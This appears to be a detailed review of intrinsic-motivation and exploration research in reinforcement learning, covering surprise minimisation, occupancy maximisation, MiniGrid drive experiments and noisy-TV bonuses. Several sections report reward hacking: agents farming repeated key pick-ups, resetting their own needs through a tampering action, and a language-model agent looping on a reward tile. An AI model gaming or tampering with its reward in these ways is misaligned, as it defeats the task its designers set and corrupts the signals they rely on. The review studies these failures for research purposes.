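A designer can influence the setpoint by choosing what the agent is used to. When Berseth and colleagues initialized the agent's model with a chosen pattern of Tetris blocks, the agent built similar patterns. Initializing the model with eight recordings of walking helped a simulated humanoid learn to walk with fewer falls.

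Without a bonus or any other reward, SMiRL agents learned to play Tetris on a small board with almost no mistakes, to dodge fireballs in a shooting game, and to keep a humanoid from sliding off a cliff. In all these worlds, things go wrong unless the agent acts. In Tetris, the estimated entropy of the board, a measure of its variety, was 17.1 under random play, 5.2 for SMiRL, and 18.6 for a curiosity-driven agent trained on random network distillation. In the cliff task, novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off.

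In the shooting game, SMiRL agents also learned to avoid surprise by ending the episode as soon as possible, because a restart brought back a familiar scene. Berseth and colleagues had to make the agents invulnerable during training. The level reward can create a similar incentive to die.

The researchers tested SMiRL with a curiosity bonus in four environments. In one, enemies chase the agent through a building with a safe room, and the doors leading to it move between episodes. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the room. With a count-based bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. This problem is very close to that of the unopened door. On a treadmill moving backwards at 1 metre per second, a novelty bonus helped the humanoid walk better and stay on longer. At the cliff, and on a pedestal where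 objects hit the humanoid, the bonus didn't help further. The paper shows these comparisons only in graphs, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

The humanoid went over the cliff when trained with curiosity alone, but adding curiosity to SMiRL seems to have done little harm. Berseth and colleagues suggest that the two can work together because curiosity measures novelty against everything the agent has ever experienced, whereas SMiRL measures surprise within a single episode. The bonus can therefore fade over training while the penalty for surprise starts afresh each episode. This agrees with the algebra for fading bonuses, but the paper doesn't report what happens with a persistent bonus or with bonuses of different sizes. Its main measure for the humanoid, the share of episodes with a fall, also wouldn't reveal an agent that stayed upright but never settled.

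### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

A surprise-minimizing agent in a predictable environment can stand still. Researchers call this the dark room problem and treat it as a failure. Standing still is the right behaviour for a satiable agent after a meal, but an agent that only avoids surprise would do it whether or not it had eaten.

Two later methods tried to avoid this by combining both motives. Fickinger and colleagues (2021) had a surprise-seeking player and a surprise-avoiding player compete, and Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained one agent with both kinds of skill. Both methods switched between motives at fixed intervals. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, made the switch depend on the environment. At the start of each episode, their program chooses whether the reward will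 be log p(s′) or −log p(s′). It learns which choice is better from the score

score = | (H − H_random) / H_random |

where H is the entropy of the states visited in the episode and H_random is the entropy for an agent that acts at random. A high score means that the agent has made its experience either much more or much less varied than chance would, which the researchers interpret as control.

In a maze where nothing moved, the agent that avoided surprise stood still, while the agent that sought surprise learned to find the goal. The adaptive agent settled on seeking surprise. In another test, the agent could catch butterflies that flew about at random. Catching them made the world more predictable, so the agent that avoided surprise caught them and the agent that sought surprise left them alone. On a large map, the adaptive agent settled on avoiding surprise and caught more than half of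 the butterflies. On a small map, where even random movement caught most of them, it learned to seek surprise and so avoided them.

If the butterflies were food, the adaptive agent would go hungry where food was easiest to get. The score measures how much the agent changes the variety of its experience, which has nothing to do with need. It also has no target value, so no amount of control counts as enough. A homeostatic agent could switch according to its drive, seeking surprise when sated and avoiding it when hungry, but this would have the same weakness as a bonus given only below a drive threshold. The agent would also have to switch within an episode, since it can become hungry long before the episode ends. Hugessen and colleagues suggest such continual switching as future work.

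### Staying alive in order to keep moving

So far, exploration has been either the only goal or an addition to another one. The maximum occupancy principle reverses the usual relationship between exploring and eating. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) summarizes it as treating rewarding states as a means of continuing to live and explore. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed the principle and tested it on agents that need food. The agent maximizes the expected value of

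Σₜ γᵗ [ α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s. It is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and largest if all available actions are equally likely. H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state after the agent takes action a in state s, and α and β are weights. The formula contains no food reward, drive or setpoint, and death matters only because a dead agent has no more choices.

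In the main simulation, the agent lives in four rooms, each with food in one corner. It has nine actions, including staying still. Each step uses one unit of energy, a visit to food adds 10, and the agent can store up to 100. With α = 1 and β = 0, the agent built up reserves, travelled between the rooms and visited all four during runs of 50,000 steps. When its energy was low, it headed for food with little or no randomness. A purely random walker died before it had covered much of the world.

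A calculation shows why the agent eats. An agent that chooses evenly among nine actions has an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2, per step. Suppose γ is 0.99, the agent has six units of energy, and food is five steps away. If it moves at random until it starves, its discounted entropy totals at most about 13. If it goes straight to the food, with no entropy for five steps, and then moves at random forever, the total is about 209. The second figure is too high because the agent will need more meals, but the gap is large enough that eating is still better.

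The same calculation shows why this reward isn't satiable. A fed agent that was certain to stay still would collect nothing, while one that acts at random collects 2.2 per step. An agent in open space with plenty of energy would stay still on only about one step in nine. The reward is also, in effect, a persistent bonus, because it depends on how varied the agent's choices are and not on what the agent has already seen, so it doesn't fade with experience.

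The agent regulates its energy well enough to survive, but not around a setpoint, as the earlier analysis of death would predict. Stored energy is useful for long trips, but when food is close by, the agent gains little from having 90 units rather than 60.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared this agent with one based on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism acts to stay in the states it expects. They proved that in a deterministic world, with discounting and no time limit, one version of such an agent is equivalent to an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. That agent can be satiable, meaning that it gains nothing by moving about when it is fed and safe. The researchers also trained simulated four-legged robots in a world without food, where the only danger was falling or jumping too high. Both kinds of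 robot survived for about the same time, but the one rewarded only for being alive spent long periods in roughly the same place, while the one that maximized its choices walked, jumped and spun.

When the researchers added food and a limited store of energy, the second kind of robot went straight to the food and began to wander after its first meal. In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving. It lured the cat around an obstacle in both directions about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

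The variety can shorten the agent's life if β is above zero, because the agent then also values unpredictable outcomes. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this with a pole-balancing cart whose controls were unreliable in one half of its world. As β rose, the agent spent more time in the unreliable half, and for some settings its life expectancy fell considerably. A higher γ makes the agent look further ahead, which can help. In a version of the four-room world with one noisy room, it reduced the time the agent spent in that room, because the agent couldn't reliably reach food from inside.

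These simulations are better evidence about motivation than about learning. In the grid worlds, the program calculated the best policy from a complete description of the environment, so the agent never had to discover where the food was. The reward-seeking agent in the four rooms tried to eat as much as possible, so it isn't a substitute for a homeostatic agent that stops when full. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) relaxes the assumption of full knowledge by giving the agent noisy observations, from which it has to estimate the true state. If the agent had to estimate its own energy, it could overestimate it and set off for food too late.

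## Controlled experiments with a satiable exploration need and a resettable drive

An agent whose need to explore can be satisfied may settle down, or it may stop exploring before it finds anything useful. In a November 2026 preprint, Metoyer compared deep-learning agents of this kind with agents that received an ordinary novelty bonus. The preprint also reports what happened when agents could relieve the same need repeatedly, and when they could reset all their needs with a single action.

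None of the agents had both a physiological drive and a novelty bonus, so these experiments do not measure how far a bonus moves an agent from its setpoint. They do test whether a satiable form of curiosity would still be useful and whether a trained agent ends up near its best policy, both of which the algebra assumes.

### Three needs and a locked door

The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. In both tasks, the agent sees only a 7-by-7 block of cells at a time. The reward is 0 for failing and 1 − 0.9t/T for finishing at step t of a T-step limit, which is almost 1 for a quick solution.

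The agent also has three needs, called explore, grasp and open. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 with a setpoint of 0. Each starts every episode at 0.5 and rises by a fixed amount, the growth rate, on every step. In DoorKey, picking up an object resets the grasp need to 0, and opening or closing a door resets the open need to 0. The explore need falls by only 0.1 each time the agent sees a view that is new in that episode. At a growth rate of 1/160, a need that the agent never reduces rises from 0.5 to its maximum in 80 steps.

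The agent receives drive-reduction reward in addition to the task reward. Its drive is the sum of the three squared needs and starts at 0.75, so drive reduction can add at most 0.75 to the total reward in one episode.

All the agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization). After each batch of experience, PPO estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected and makes it more or less likely, while limiting how much any one update can change the policy. Each run lasted 2 million steps with γ = 0.99, and most settings had 20 runs with different random seeds. Metoyer counts a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

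### A need to explore against a novelty bonus

The agents solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs with all three needs and a growth rate of 1/160, and in 11 with the task reward alone. The grasp and open needs reward two steps in the solution, so the improvement isn't yet evidence for satiable curiosity. Early in an episode, picking up the key and opening the door each earn about 0.25.

Metoyer therefore ran agents with only the explore need. The comparison group received a count-based bonus of 0.001/√N for each view, with the counts reset every episode. For a fair comparison, Metoyer scaled the reward from the explore need so that an agent acting at random would earn as much from it, on average, as from the novelty bonus. The agents trained on the 8×8 grid, so the 16×16 results measure how well they handled larger layouts.

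| Reward for exploring | Matched coefficient | Solved, 8×8 | Solved, 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore need, growth rate 1/640 | 1.226 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Explore need, growth rate 1/160 | 7.355 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Episodic novelty bonus | – | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The novelty bonus did better in every comparison. The difference between 6 and 8 runs is too small to mean much by itself, but success on the larger grid, averaged over training, was 0.58 with the bonus and 0.33 with the explore need. Even the better of the two explore-need groups solved the 8×8 task no more often than agents with the task reward alone, so the need may have added nothing.

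A likely reason is that the need runs out early. Ignoring growth, the first five new views in an episode give rewards of 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 before scaling, which brings the need to zero. The agent can find several of these views just by turning on the spot. After that, a new view only offsets the need's growth since the last one. At a growth rate of 1/640 per step, fifteen well-spaced new views are enough to meet the need for a whole 640-step episode, and the first room alone may contain that many. A satiable need is supposed to run out, but here that can happen before the agent has looked for the goal in the other room. The novelty bonus rewards the sixteenth new view as much as the first.

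The complete failure at 1/160 is harder to interpret. The agent has to find a new view every 16 steps to keep the need from growing. Random agents earned only a sixth as much from the need at this growth rate as at 1/640, so the coefficient is six times larger, and it multiplies the penalties too. If the need climbs from 0.5 to its maximum, the agent loses 5.5, more than five times the value of the task, whereas the novelty bonus for the first sight of a view is 0.001. The two rewards match on average for a random agent, but their scales differ greatly, and that alone might have prevented learning. The comparison at 1/640 is fairer because the coefficient there is close to 1.

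These runs could not show whether either kind of agent would ever rest, because reaching the goal ends the episode.

Metoyer also expected needs that grow back to speed up learning by putting the agent under time pressure, but they didn't. With all three needs, agents first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps at a growth rate of 1/160, 222,000 at 1/640, and 283,000 when the needs never grew back. Needs that never grow back act as one-time rewards, so the three-need agents seem to have succeeded because they were rewarded once for the key and once for the door. Curiosity is less useful when the designer already knows which steps to reward.

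### Relieving the same need over and over

Once a need has grown back, the agent can relieve it again. In DoorKey, the easy way to do this is to drop the key and pick it up again. This is farming, because it doesn't help solve the task. Metoyer counted a run as farming if it did not solve the task and ended with more than five rewarded repeats per episode.

Farming became much more common as the growth rate of the grasp need increased. The agent farmed in no runs at 1/640 or 1/160, but in 4 of 20 at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. When the need grows faster, it has risen further by the time the agent picks up the key again, so each pick-up earns more reward.

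Farming lowered the agents' return over a whole episode, because each pick-up only offset the latest growth in that need while the other two needs kept growing. Metoyer replayed nine farming agents, trained at a growth rate of 1/20, on 200 layouts. Their discounted return averaged −0.94, and the best of their 1,749 unsuccessful episodes returned −0.54. Every layout had a solution that returned at least 0.97. On all but one layout, the best solution found included dropping the key and picking it up again once, so one repeat can be worthwhile at this growth rate. The farmers, however, attempted 137 to 184 pick-ups per episode.

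On average, the agents' grasp need stayed between 0.10 and 0.33, their explore need between 0.90 and 0.96, and their open need at its maximum. These averages are approximate because the replay program missed door events in some episodes, but they imply a total drive of about 1.9, up from 0.75 at the start. Apart from the task reward, the agents were rewarded only for reducing their drive, yet they kept one need near its setpoint by repeating an easy action and neglected the other two.

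Whether agents farmed also depended on a technical detail of training called advantage normalization. Before updating the policy, many PPO programs take each action's advantage, A (its estimated edge over the agent's usual behaviour), and rescale it within the batch:

Ã = (A − mean) / standard deviation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, explains that normalizing advantages keeps updates from becoming too aggressive when advantages are large or vanishing when they are tiny. Programs often compute the mean and standard deviation over a minibatch, a small part of the batch, and these can be noisy. Metoyer's runs used minibatches of 512 steps. Suppose the mean is zero and picking up the key again has an advantage of 0.02. If little else happens in the minibatch and the standard deviation is 0.01, the normalized advantage is 2. If the agent also reaches the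 goal a few times and the standard deviation is 0.1, it is 0.2. A trivial gain can therefore have a large effect on the policy when nothing more important happens in the same minibatch.

In DoorKey at a growth rate of 1/40, 27 of 60 runs farmed with normalization and none of 60 did without it, across three weights on the drive reward. In a later comparison, 9 of 20 runs farmed with normalization and none of 20 did without it, as Metoyer had predicted. Amplified small gains would explain this result, but no experiment isolated them as the cause.

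Research on language models gives mixed evidence about how much normalization matters. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) object that advantages should shrink as a policy nears its optimum, and that dividing them by a small standard deviation turns the remaining estimation noise into a large training signal. Removing normalization improved their results on held-out mathematics problems. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training language models to reason, compared two forms of normalization with none and found no significant difference.

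Turning normalization off didn't solve every problem in MiniGrid either. Without it, agents with the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 0 of 20 runs instead of 11, presumably because the rare successes were no longer amplified. Turning it off also didn't stop farming when farming really did earn more reward. Metoyer tried a fixed bonus for each event, which didn't shrink with repetition. Without normalization, all 20 runs farmed this bonus, with about 297 pick-ups and a total bonus of 77 per episode, roughly a hundred times the most that the three needs could provide. Farming was the best strategy available to the agent, since the task is worth less than 1.

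Farming had two different causes. The reward favours it when the bonus is uncapped. With the drive, farming was a learning error, and changing the training procedure removed it.

In KeyCorridor the mistake was temporary. Agents went through a phase of repeated pick-ups, and the median peak rose with the growth rate, from 8 per episode at 1/160 to 28 at 1/20. By the end of training the median was between 1.0 and 1.7, and every run had solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that 12 of 20 runs would farm at the fastest rate. Agents learned this task sooner than DoorKey, which may have left less time for the habit to form.

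Two attempts to explain the farming failed. Metoyer had proposed a formula for the incentive to farm, based on how much discounted drive the drop-and-regrab loop saves. By this formula, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 should have cut the number of farmers from 7 of 10 to between 0 and 2, but 7 still farmed. The second explanation was that farming becomes a habit before the agent has ever found the goal. If so, starting agents in the goal room early in training should have prevented it, but agents farmed in 10 of 20 runs with these starts, compared with 9 without them.

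### An action that resets the needs

Reward tampering, or wireheading, means changing the reward channel or its inputs instead of doing what the designer wanted to reward. MiniGrid's "done" action normally does nothing in either task, but Metoyer altered it to set all three needs to zero. The agent receives the resulting drop in drive as reward, which is 0.75 if it uses the action on the first step of an episode.

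| Task and growth rate | Advantage normalization | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across DoorKey, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. Agents with the reset also did worse than agents with no needs. With normalization on, agents given only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs in DoorKey and all 20 in KeyCorridor.

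The agents would have earned more of their own reward by solving the task than by giving up on it. An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75, however often it presses, while one that presses once and then walks to the goal can earn both rewards. A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps, so the goal would add about 0.82 after discounting, for a total of roughly 1.57 minus a small loss as the needs grow back. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that solving the task always earned more than the maximum possible without solving it, with returns of at least 1.46 in the settings that included the reset.

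The best policy does tamper, but only once or twice per episode, and it gains very little. Metoyer worked out the best policy for a simplified 7-by-5 grid, where the reset raised the return by 0.012 at a growth rate of 1/160 and by 0.048 at 1/40.

The trained agents' choices, by contrast, stayed close to random, and their episodes averaged 607 to 635 steps, almost the full limit. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them. They did adjust how often they pressed. With normalization on, they pressed on 6% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 27% when needs grew fast, compared with 14% for an agent choosing evenly among seven actions. Metoyer considers it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

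Judged by the drive alone, these agents succeeded. In replays, their average drive was between 0.02 and 0.04, and they collected 93–96% of the most that any policy could earn from the needs. But they kept their internal variables very near the setpoint by resetting them, which is like an animal or robot that needs food having an energy gauge that always reads full. If an agent can alter its own readings, a test of whether it seeks the setpoint would have to measure its body separately.

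Metoyer then penalized the agent for each press, with a growth rate of 1/160 and normalization on. Without a penalty, 1 of 20 runs solved DoorKey. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 runs did, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did. At 0.1, seven of the successful agents still pressed at least once per episode, and learning was slower than for agents without the reset. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1.

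A rough calculation suggests why the change came between 0.01 and 0.1. When presses carried no charge, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps. Each need grows by 0.1 in that time, so a press removes at most 0.03 of drive. With a charge of 0.01, that press still gives a net gain at the moment the agent makes it, but with a charge of 0.1 it doesn't. The best policy on the simplified grid stops pressing at a charge of about 0.011, because pressing now leaves less drive to relieve later.

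### The gap between the best policy and the learned one

A learner can only adjust its current policy using the experience that policy produces, so it may take a very long time to reach the best policy or may never reach it.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse one way this happens. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the size of an action's update depends on how often the agent takes it, so a good action that the agent rarely tries improves very slowly. In one of their examples, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts out choosing the best one 1% of the time. The standard method drifts towards a worse action and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. This can happen even with perfect information about which direction to move in. The analysis concerns agents that have become too committed to a wrong action, whereas Metoyer's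 tampering agents never committed to anything.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) offers a closer parallel. It turns a set of small worlds for testing safety into text games, including one in which the agent is meant to complete laps of a track marked with arrow tiles that give reward. The language model GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single tile and averaged a visible reward of 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.1, so here too the exploit earned less than the task. Neither model had any training on the game. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the reward, the models settled into whatever behavior earned reward early on, before they had found safer strategies. Adding an entropy term, which encourages varied actions, did not fix this. In at least one of the games, as Metoyer points out, the exploit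 earned more visible reward than the intended behavior, so not all of the results are failures of learning.

Metoyer offers an explanation for the collapse in MiniGrid but did not test it. A nearly random agent presses about 91 times in a full episode, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the available 0.75. From the needs, it mainly still has to learn when to press. Each press brings immediate relief, but the agent hardly ever reaches the goal. When the program normalizes the advantages, the frequent relief therefore sets the scale, and the goal has less influence.

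Some of the training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before their success declined. The other 70 apparently reached the goal by luck and learned nothing from it.

Normalization can't be the whole explanation, since the runs without it failed too. A simpler effect may have contributed in DoorKey. The three needs helped agents there mainly by rewarding them for the key and the door, and a reset removes that help. If the grasp need is at 0.05 because the agent has just pressed, picking up the key earns 0.0025 instead of 0.25. That leaves little more than the task reward, which was never enough to learn DoorKey without normalization. This doesn't account for KeyCorridor, where the task reward alone was enough in every run,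 yet adding the reset made every run fail.

The entropy term is another possible cause. Metoyer's version of PPO included one with a small, constant coefficient of 0.01. It isn't part of the reward, but it works rather like a persistent exploration bonus that encourages random choices. An agent whose needs are always close to zero has little to gain or lose from most of its actions, so even a weak push towards randomness might determine its behaviour. Metoyer did not vary the coefficient but calls it the most important untested setting. If the entropy term were responsible, these runs would be an accidental example of a persistent incentive to explore dominating behaviour once an agent's needs have been met.

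### How far the results can be trusted

The study is most unusual for how many predictions Metoyer made in advance. The preprint lists 94, grouped into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 were not supported. The failures included the temptation formula, the spread of farming to KeyCorridor, and the claim that agents would keep tampering at a price of 0.1. Since Metoyer reports this many failures, the results were probably not selected to be flattering. The main differences, such as 20 of 20 versus 1 of 20, are also so large that they would hardly ever arise by chance.

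Readers can't confirm that Metoyer registered the predictions in advance, because no outside service timestamped the files and the lock times, all from 26 and 27 October 2026, are self-reported. From the third round on, Metoyer recorded a digital fingerprint of each prediction file, so readers can check that the published file matches its fingerprint, but not when Metoyer made the fingerprint.

The argument that solving was optimal was made after all the experiments had finished. Its calculation covers 200 layouts per task, with one discount factor and one weight on the drive reward. It also assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, although the trained agents saw only part of it. The cap of 0.75 doesn't depend on these choices. But the explore-only agents used larger weights, up to 7.355, so the calculation doesn't show that solving was the best policy for them.

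The training program also failed to register any door event during the first episode in each of 16 parallel copies of the world. Those episodes were a small part of the 2 million steps, but Metoyer warns against assuming that the fault had no effect. The rule for counting farmers twice counted agents that had learned nothing as farmers, because they wandered long enough to pick up the key more than five times. Metoyer changed the rule for the last round.

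These results are limited to one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout, and two small tasks. Farming differed between the two tasks and between normalized and unnormalized training, so it would be rash to expect the same numbers from a robot or an agent trained with Q-learning. The collapse under the reset appeared in every setting tried, which makes it more likely to occur elsewhere.

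A few searches turned up no reply or replication. The work would be easy to repeat, since the code is public and the last four rounds took less than 13 hours on one desktop-class computer. The program already contains a drive and a novelty bonus, and it can log the needs at every step, so adding the bonus to the three-need agent would take little work. The needs would still be artificial, but the experiment would directly measure how a bonus of a given size changes the average drive.

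Metoyer also leaves open whether agents would tamper with a novelty bonus if they could erase the memory behind it. Each erasure would make familiar views new again, like the static on the noisy TV. Unlike the relief from resetting a drive, the total bonus would not be capped by the agent's starting needs, so repeated tampering could be the best policy as well as the learned one.

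## Controlled experiments on bonuses in agents with ordinary task rewards

Most experiments on exploration bonuses use agents that are rewarded for completing a task rather than for meeting a need. Typically the agent gets a reward of about 1 for reaching a goal, however often it has reached it in earlier episodes. Such an agent has no setpoint, so these studies can't show whether a bonus would make an agent neglect a need. They do show how a bonus changes the behaviour of trained agents, which may be far from the optimal policies that the algebra describes.

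### The noisy television, built

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a noisy television, originally a thought experiment, in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. With that reward alone, the agent never found the goal in any trial. With an added prediction-error bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

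The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The paper shows this only as learning curves, which average three runs by default, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

If the bonus is the negative log-probability of what the agent sees, an agent with a perfect model still receives an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome. For a television that switches to one of 30 equally likely channels at each button press, the average bonus is ln 30, or about 3.4, on both the first press and the thousandth.

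Burda and colleagues add that this can happen even in a predictable world, because a weak model or a limited view can make it look unpredictable. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) seems to have found a case of this in MultiRoom, a MiniGrid task in which the agent crosses a chain of rooms. The paper tested ICM, the intrinsic curiosity module, which rewards prediction error on learned features. ICM kept rewarding the agent for turning, so the agent turned more and moved forward less than it did with the paper's own bonus, and the difference grew with the size of the map. Turning probably stayed hard to predict because each turn brings a different part of the room into view. ICM clearly helped in maps of three and four rooms, but in the smallest map, where the agent needed no help, the agent with ICM finished slightly below one without a bonus.

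### Bonuses that resist static

ICM was itself an attempt to avoid the television problem. Its features are meant to keep only information about things the agent can affect, which should filter out a screen that flickers on its own. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails once the agent holds the remote control, because the agent can then affect the screen. One of the two bonuses in the nine-room maze used features of this kind.

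The same paper reports that agents with count-based bonuses reliably avoided noisy televisions in MiniGrid. The thirty channels soon become familiar, so the bonus for watching them shrinks, but with a raw count, static that never repeats would receive the full bonus every time.

Another approach is to estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a second network, the critic, to predict the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can. The bonus is

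i = current error − critic's estimate of the remaining error

If static gives an error of 0.8 and the critic has learned to expect 0.8, the bonus is zero. In a small grid world with both learnable and random parts, agents with this bonus learned faster and built a more accurate model than agents with prediction-error, count-based or random-network-distillation bonuses.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use a learning-progress bonus, which is the expected error of the model's previous version minus the current version's error. They report that their agent explored more of a noisy 3D maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than the alternatives did.

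Both methods aim to turn a persistent bonus into a fading one, but even a small remaining bonus could matter for a homeostatic agent. Bhaskara and Wang train their critic on the error left just after the model updates on the same observation. Suppose each update moves the prediction 1% of the way towards the picture on the screen. The error on that picture then falls by 1% even if the picture is pure static, so the critic slightly underestimates the noise. Static with an error of 1 would keep producing a bonus of about 0.01 per step unless the updates got smaller, and at γ = 0.99 that equals the deviation cost of a drive of 1. The method of Hou and colleagues should avoid this because it measures both errors on observations the model hasn't yet trained on.

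### Measured changes in MiniGrid

Many studies of bonuses report only how much task reward the agent earns. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, also measured where the agents went. They trained PPO agents in MiniGrid with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting, mostly in maps that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they had normal behaviour to compare with. They tested three bonuses:

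- State Count is the usual count-based bonus, 1/√N.
- Max Entropy pays the entropy of the agent's choice of action, so it lasts for as long as the agent's choices stay varied.
- ICM pays for prediction error, as above.

They also ran each bonus with generalized reward matching (GRM), a form of Forbes and colleagues' repayment method. In theory, GRM leaves the best policy unchanged.

To compare behaviour, they ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts and counted its visits to every cell. If S(c) is the number of visits to cell c with the bonus and S₀(c) the number without it, then

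divergence = (1/5000) Σ |S(c) − S₀(c)|

The divergence is 0 if both agents divide their time among the cells in the same way and 2 if they never visit the same cell. Half the divergence is the share of time the agent spends in different places, so 0.4 means 20%. In each table entry below, the first number is for the plain bonus and the second is for the bonus with GRM.

| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty-16x16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
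|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Count | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Max Entropy | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

GRM reduced the divergence in five of the twelve comparisons and increased it in seven. The average divergence was 0.59 without GRM and 0.60 with it. By this measure, the correction didn't bring the agents closer to their behaviour without a bonus.

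The theorem concerns the best policy, and not all of these agents had reached it, so these results don't refute the theorem. Training may have been short. The paper gives three training lengths, from 2 million to 20.48 million frames, and the settings it lists multiply to about 2 million. In two of the comparisons, State Count also had a smaller coefficient with GRM than without it.

The divergence is hard to interpret. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report how much two agents without a bonus differ from each other. They could differ a lot, since in DoorKey and RedBlueDoors two of the ten agents without a bonus never learned the task properly. Divergence also isn't always bad. In the empty room, the agents without a bonus sometimes took a route with extra turns, and Max Entropy agents diverged from them partly by taking a better route.

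In DoorKey-8x8, all three bonuses led to earlier success. In a larger version of DoorKey, only State Count agents learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six with it. In FourRooms, where agents could learn without a bonus, five of the six bonus versions earned less task reward than agents without one. ICM and Max Entropy agents there spent much of their time searching the first room and its neighbours and seldom found the room with the goal. In RedBlueDoors, Max Entropy agents learned to open the red door but then seemed to ignore the blue one.

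The researchers tuned the coefficients of all these bonuses for each map, so an untuned bonus could easily do more damage. The tuned values for Max Entropy, which needn't fade, were between ten and a million times smaller than those for State Count. The algebra predicts a difference in this direction, although the two bonuses also have different natural scales.

### Maximizing a bonus without learning much

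An agent could also maximize its bonus perfectly and still explore badly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for several common bonuses. The study is theoretical, with constructed examples and no trained agents.

They compare two policies by asking whether the records of one could replace the records of the other. Suppose someone has a long record of what happened under policy π, without knowing which of the possible worlds it came from, and uses it to generate imitation records of policy ρ. The error is

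δ = min over methods of imitation ( max over possible worlds TV( imitation, real records of ρ ) )

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for any length of ρ's record, a long enough record of π makes this error as small as one likes. If the reverse is false, π explores strictly better.

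Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes an irreversible choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. Playing with the display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent hears the alarm either way.

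An agent that inspected can imitate the records of one that played by generating the random digits itself. An agent that played can't recover the missing answer, because after any finite silence the alarm might still ring later. The best it can do is guess, for an error of 1/2. Inspecting is therefore strictly better exploration, but most of the bonuses favour playing:

- With a count-based bonus, every best policy skips the inspection if the agent adds up its bonuses over 64 steps or more. With the display off, the agent sees the same few observations again and again, and their counts rise faster.
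- With a prediction-error bonus, the best policies skip it at every discount factor below 1. The display is a noisy television.
- With empowerment, they skip it too, because button presses control part of what the active display shows.
- With information gain, the best policies inspect over any finite number of steps and at any discount factor below 1. Over an endless run without discounting, every policy collects exactly 2 bits, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them. An agent that never inspected becomes almost certain, after a long silence, that the alarm will never ring.

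Viteri and colleagues prove that this last failure can't happen if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. Under those conditions, a policy that explores strictly better than another also has a higher undiscounted total information gain.

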